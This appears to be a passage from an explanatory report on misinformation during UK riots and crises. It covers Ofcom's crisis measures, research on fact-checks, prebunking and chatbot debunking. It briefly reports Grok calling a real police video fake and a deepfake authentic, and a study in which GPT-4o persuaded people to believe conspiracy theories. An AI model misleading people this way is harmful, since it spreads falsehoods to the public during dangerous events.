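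The larger gap is in what Ofcom's definition covers. It requires a serious threat to public safety linked to a surge in illegal content or content harmful to children. Several groups asked Ofcom to include pandemics, environmental disasters and misinformation, but it replied that the Act doesn't give it the power. In Eastbrook, a surge of posts urging people to burn down the hostel would meet the definition, but the claim about the reservoir probably wouldn't unless the people spreading it knew it was false and meant to cause harm.

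Ofcom published its measures on 9 June 2026, the day after a serious knife attack in Belfast that was followed by racist violence, arson and attacks on police. In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding civil unrest in Belfast* (2026), Ofcom told platforms not to wait for Parliament before following the measures. The government laid them before Parliament on 18 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology laid before Parliament draft* (2026). On its page *Online Safety* (2025), updated on 16 November 2026, Ofcom says it had accelerated the measures but gives no date on which they took effect.

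Timms (2026), in *Don't let free speech be the victim of the Belfast riots*, accused the government of using unrest as an excuse to clamp down on social media. However, Ofcom had begun work on the measures on 23 October 2024 and approved them in late May 2026, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). A better reason for concern is that moderators make more mistakes when they hurry. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Ofcom accepted this risk and judged the measures proportionate. The post-crisis reviews could show how many lawful posts platforms removed by mistake, but platforms don't have to publish these reviews.

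### The dispute after Southport

The committee of MPs that investigated the 2024 riots concluded that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force. Baroness Jones, then the minister responsible, told the MPs that it would have made a "real" and "material" difference, because Ofcom could have insisted that platforms take down illegal posts.

The minister and the MPs were partly talking about different posts. The Act covers explicit calls for violence and the stirring up of racial hatred, such as the message about setting fire to hotels. It doesn't cover a false claim that the attacker was an asylum seeker, because immigration status isn't a protected characteristic. The minister is right if the calls for violence brought people onto the streets, and the MPs are right if the rumour did. The evidence from Southport doesn't settle how much each contributed.

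In July 2025 the MPs asked the government to make platforms show fact-checked misinformation to fewer people and take stricter steps in a crisis. They also wanted visible labels on all AI content, a law covering generative AI platforms and regulation of the advertising that pays for viral falsehoods. The government replied in October. According to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), it rejected a new law on generative AI, saying the Act already covered AI content and services, although Ofcom had told the MPs that the legal position was "not entirely clear". The government promised only to keep advertising under review.

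Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, called the government complacent and said it was "only a matter of time" before the riots happened again, according to PoliticsHome's *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns*. She made the point again in January 2026 during a debate about sexual deepfakes, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026), and the committee repeated its demands in May.

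The government shifted its position slightly after Belfast. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Secretary of State, re* (2026) summarises a letter of 29 June in which the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the largest platforms would have to enforce their own rules on misinformation consistently from 2027, even against lawful posts. But a platform could avoid most of this by weakening its rules. Kendall also promised to review whether emergency powers could make reliable news more prominent in a crisis. Two days after the letter, a minister told Onwurah that adding misinformation to the crisis measures was "very much under consideration", according to Westminster Brief's *Ofcom crisis response protocol*.

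The committee's main remedy is for platforms to demote fact-checked misinformation, which they can't do until someone has checked the facts. The police didn't deny the false name until the day after the murders, so demotion could have limited the rumour in the hours before the first riot, but not on the evening when it first spread.

### The Turing Institute's proposals

In February 2026, the Turing Institute researchers who counted 15 crises involving AI threats called for a government plan specifically for such threats. According to Full Fact (2026), several British institutions share responsibility for crisis communication and online safety, but none has the job of keeping reliable information visible when people most need it. To address this, a plan could at least settle in advance who contacts the chatbot companies and who speaks to the public.

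The researchers also want chatbots to warn users during an unfolding incident that they can't rely on the chatbots' answers. The Independent reports two of the errors behind this proposal. Grok said a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest was fake, a claim that got two million views, and it said a deepfake image from the Bondi Beach attack was authentic. A warning would be true and easy to add, but Hoes and colleagues found that general warnings about misinformation also reduce belief in accurate statements. It would therefore be better for a chatbot to add what is known, when it last checked and where official updates will appear.

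Another proposal is for the government to send fact-checking guidance to schools, universities and the public. Newswav's *Investigation urged into AI tools driving fake news to generate income* reports a proposal for Ofcom to use a consultation on fraudulent advertising to examine AI tools that companies market as a source of "passive income". This would target services like the one Channel3Now's owners used, and it would happen before a crisis, when there is time to investigate.

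### Filling the void

Health agencies have spent longer than most authorities working on how to talk to the public when facts are scarce. In what the World Health Organization calls infodemic management, staff first collect questions from social media, web searches, telephone hotlines and health workers, and sort them by topic. They look for questions that are becoming more common and that official advice doesn't answer. They then publish an answer where people are asking, preferably through someone those people trust, and check whether people stop asking.

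Tina Purnat and colleagues described one such system in *Infodemic signal detection during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). They sorted online posts into topics and measured how fast each topic grew from week to week, which let them spot possible information voids without first deciding which posts were false. This is useful in a crisis because people need answers to questions such as "why is the water brown?" whether or not a rumour has started. A weekly report would be too slow for Eastbrook, but the water company could sort its phone calls by topic and measure each topic's growth every hour.

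Such systems are hard to evaluate, because people also stop asking a question when they lose interest or the outbreak ends. Trials of the messages provide better evidence. In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (2020), Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelley Liu worked with a trusted civil society organisation in Zimbabwe that had 27,000 newsletter subscribers on WhatsApp. They randomly chose which subscribers would be first to get messages correcting COVID-19 misinformation. In a survey of 864 subscribers, the messages improved knowledge by 0.26 standard deviations and reduced the share who broke lockdown rules by 30 percentage points. The second figure is surprisingly large, and it comes from the kind of indirect list question used to measure xenophobia in Russia. Such questions give imprecise results, so the true effect may be much smaller.

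A larger trial in the United States found a small effect on behaviour. Emily Breza and colleagues showed Facebook users short videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home, reaching nearly 12 million users before Thanksgiving in 2020 and more than 23 million before Christmas. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections* (2021) reports that people in counties with more adverts travelled slightly less before the holidays, and that infections afterwards were 3.5% lower in the areas that got the adverts. The videos gave advice and didn't correct a rumour, but the trial measured infections instead of opinions, which very few studies of misinformation do.

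Official statements work only if they are true and people believe them. Police may have helped prevent a riot by quickly describing the driver at Liverpool's victory parade, while the official denial in Guangdong in 2003 made people more afraid.

### How well corrections work

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). Reading a fact-check reduced belief in the false claim by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while reading the false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

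In other trials, the effect did not last as long. John Carey and colleagues studied fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (2022). The fact-checks initially reduced false beliefs, especially among the people most likely to hold them, but the improvement was gone by later surveys, even among people who had seen several fact-checks. An effect that fades within weeks may be enough during a riot, but it is less useful in a long epidemic.

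Corrections may also work less well when a threat is new. In a study in Brazil, Carey and colleagues (2020) found that correcting myths about the Zika virus didn't reduce belief in them, and made people less sure of some facts about the disease. Corrections about yellow fever, which Brazilians had known for much longer, worked better.

A person can accept a correction without changing their attitude to the people involved. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan et al., 2020) found that fact-checks made Donald Trump's supporters more accurate about his claims on crime and unemployment but didn't make them like him less. Somebody in Southport could similarly have accepted that the killer wasn't an asylum seeker and still wanted to attack a hotel that housed asylum seekers.

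A correction can still work after people have read a false claim. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Nadia Brashier and colleagues showed participants "true" or "false" tags before, during or after they read a headline. A week later, tags shown afterwards had reduced mistakes about the headlines by 25%, compared with 9% for tags shown during reading and 6% for tags shown before. But the participants all saw the tags, and in a real crisis many people don't see the correction or don't believe it. After riots in Epsom in 2026, an MP told Parliament that false information was still trending on X two days after the police had clarified the facts.

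### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means teaching people about common tricks, such as frightening language or a false choice between two extremes, before they meet a particular falsehood, so nobody has to predict the next rumour. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about such tricks and ran two as adverts on YouTube. Within a day, viewers answered one question about a made-up post, and about 5% more of them recognised the trick than in a group that hadn't seen the video. The gain is small, but an advert can reach millions of people for a few cents each.

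Rakoen Maertens and colleagues tested how long prebunking lasts in five experiments with more than 11,000 people (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of a game faded faster. The effects faded mainly because people forgot what they had learned, and a short reminder helped.

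Prebunking games may not teach people to tell true news from false. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments with these games and found that players mostly became more inclined to call any headline false. This would be harmful in a flood, when most of the warnings people get are true. Recognising a manipulation technique also doesn't settle whether a claim is accurate, since a genuine evacuation order may use frightening language and leave people only two choices.

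### Arguing with a chatbot

A chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, which a standard fact-check can't. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

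Conversations with the model reduced confidence in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on the study's 100-point scale, so a typical believer remained more convinced than not. About a quarter of the believers dropped below the midpoint. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

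Language models can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against theories that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling it to use only accurate information made its arguments for the conspiracies much less persuasive. Developers can therefore reduce the risk, but a propagandist using a downloaded model would leave that instruction out.

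### The first hours

In nearly all of these trials, the information needed to answer the false claims already existed. The conspiracy theories included the murder of President Kennedy and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which people have investigated for decades, and GPT-4 Turbo had been trained on much of what they wrote. A chatbot asked to name an attacker an hour after an attack has no comparable information, and Grok's mistakes show that it can give a false answer if it responds anyway. The participants had also agreed to take part and gave the model eight minutes of attention, while people who are angry about a murder may not look for someone to argue with.

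Before the facts are known, the police can say that they haven't released a name, that any name online is a guess, and when they will next speak. They can also prepare for rumours that recur, such as the claim that an attacker is an asylum seeker, by explaining that people made the same claim after earlier attacks before anyone knew who was responsible. This is a specific kind of prebunking that avoids telling people to doubt everything. The risk is that the claim will sometimes turn out to be true, so the police should say only that nobody knows yet.

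How much a correction achieves depends on whom it reaches. Suppose that 150 people in Eastbrook believe the reservoir is poisoned, and the water company's message reaches 90 of them within an hour. If half of those 90 change their minds, 105 believers remain. If the ten who planned to go to the hostel are typical believers, seven will still go. But they may be the people who trust the company least, in which case all ten will still go.
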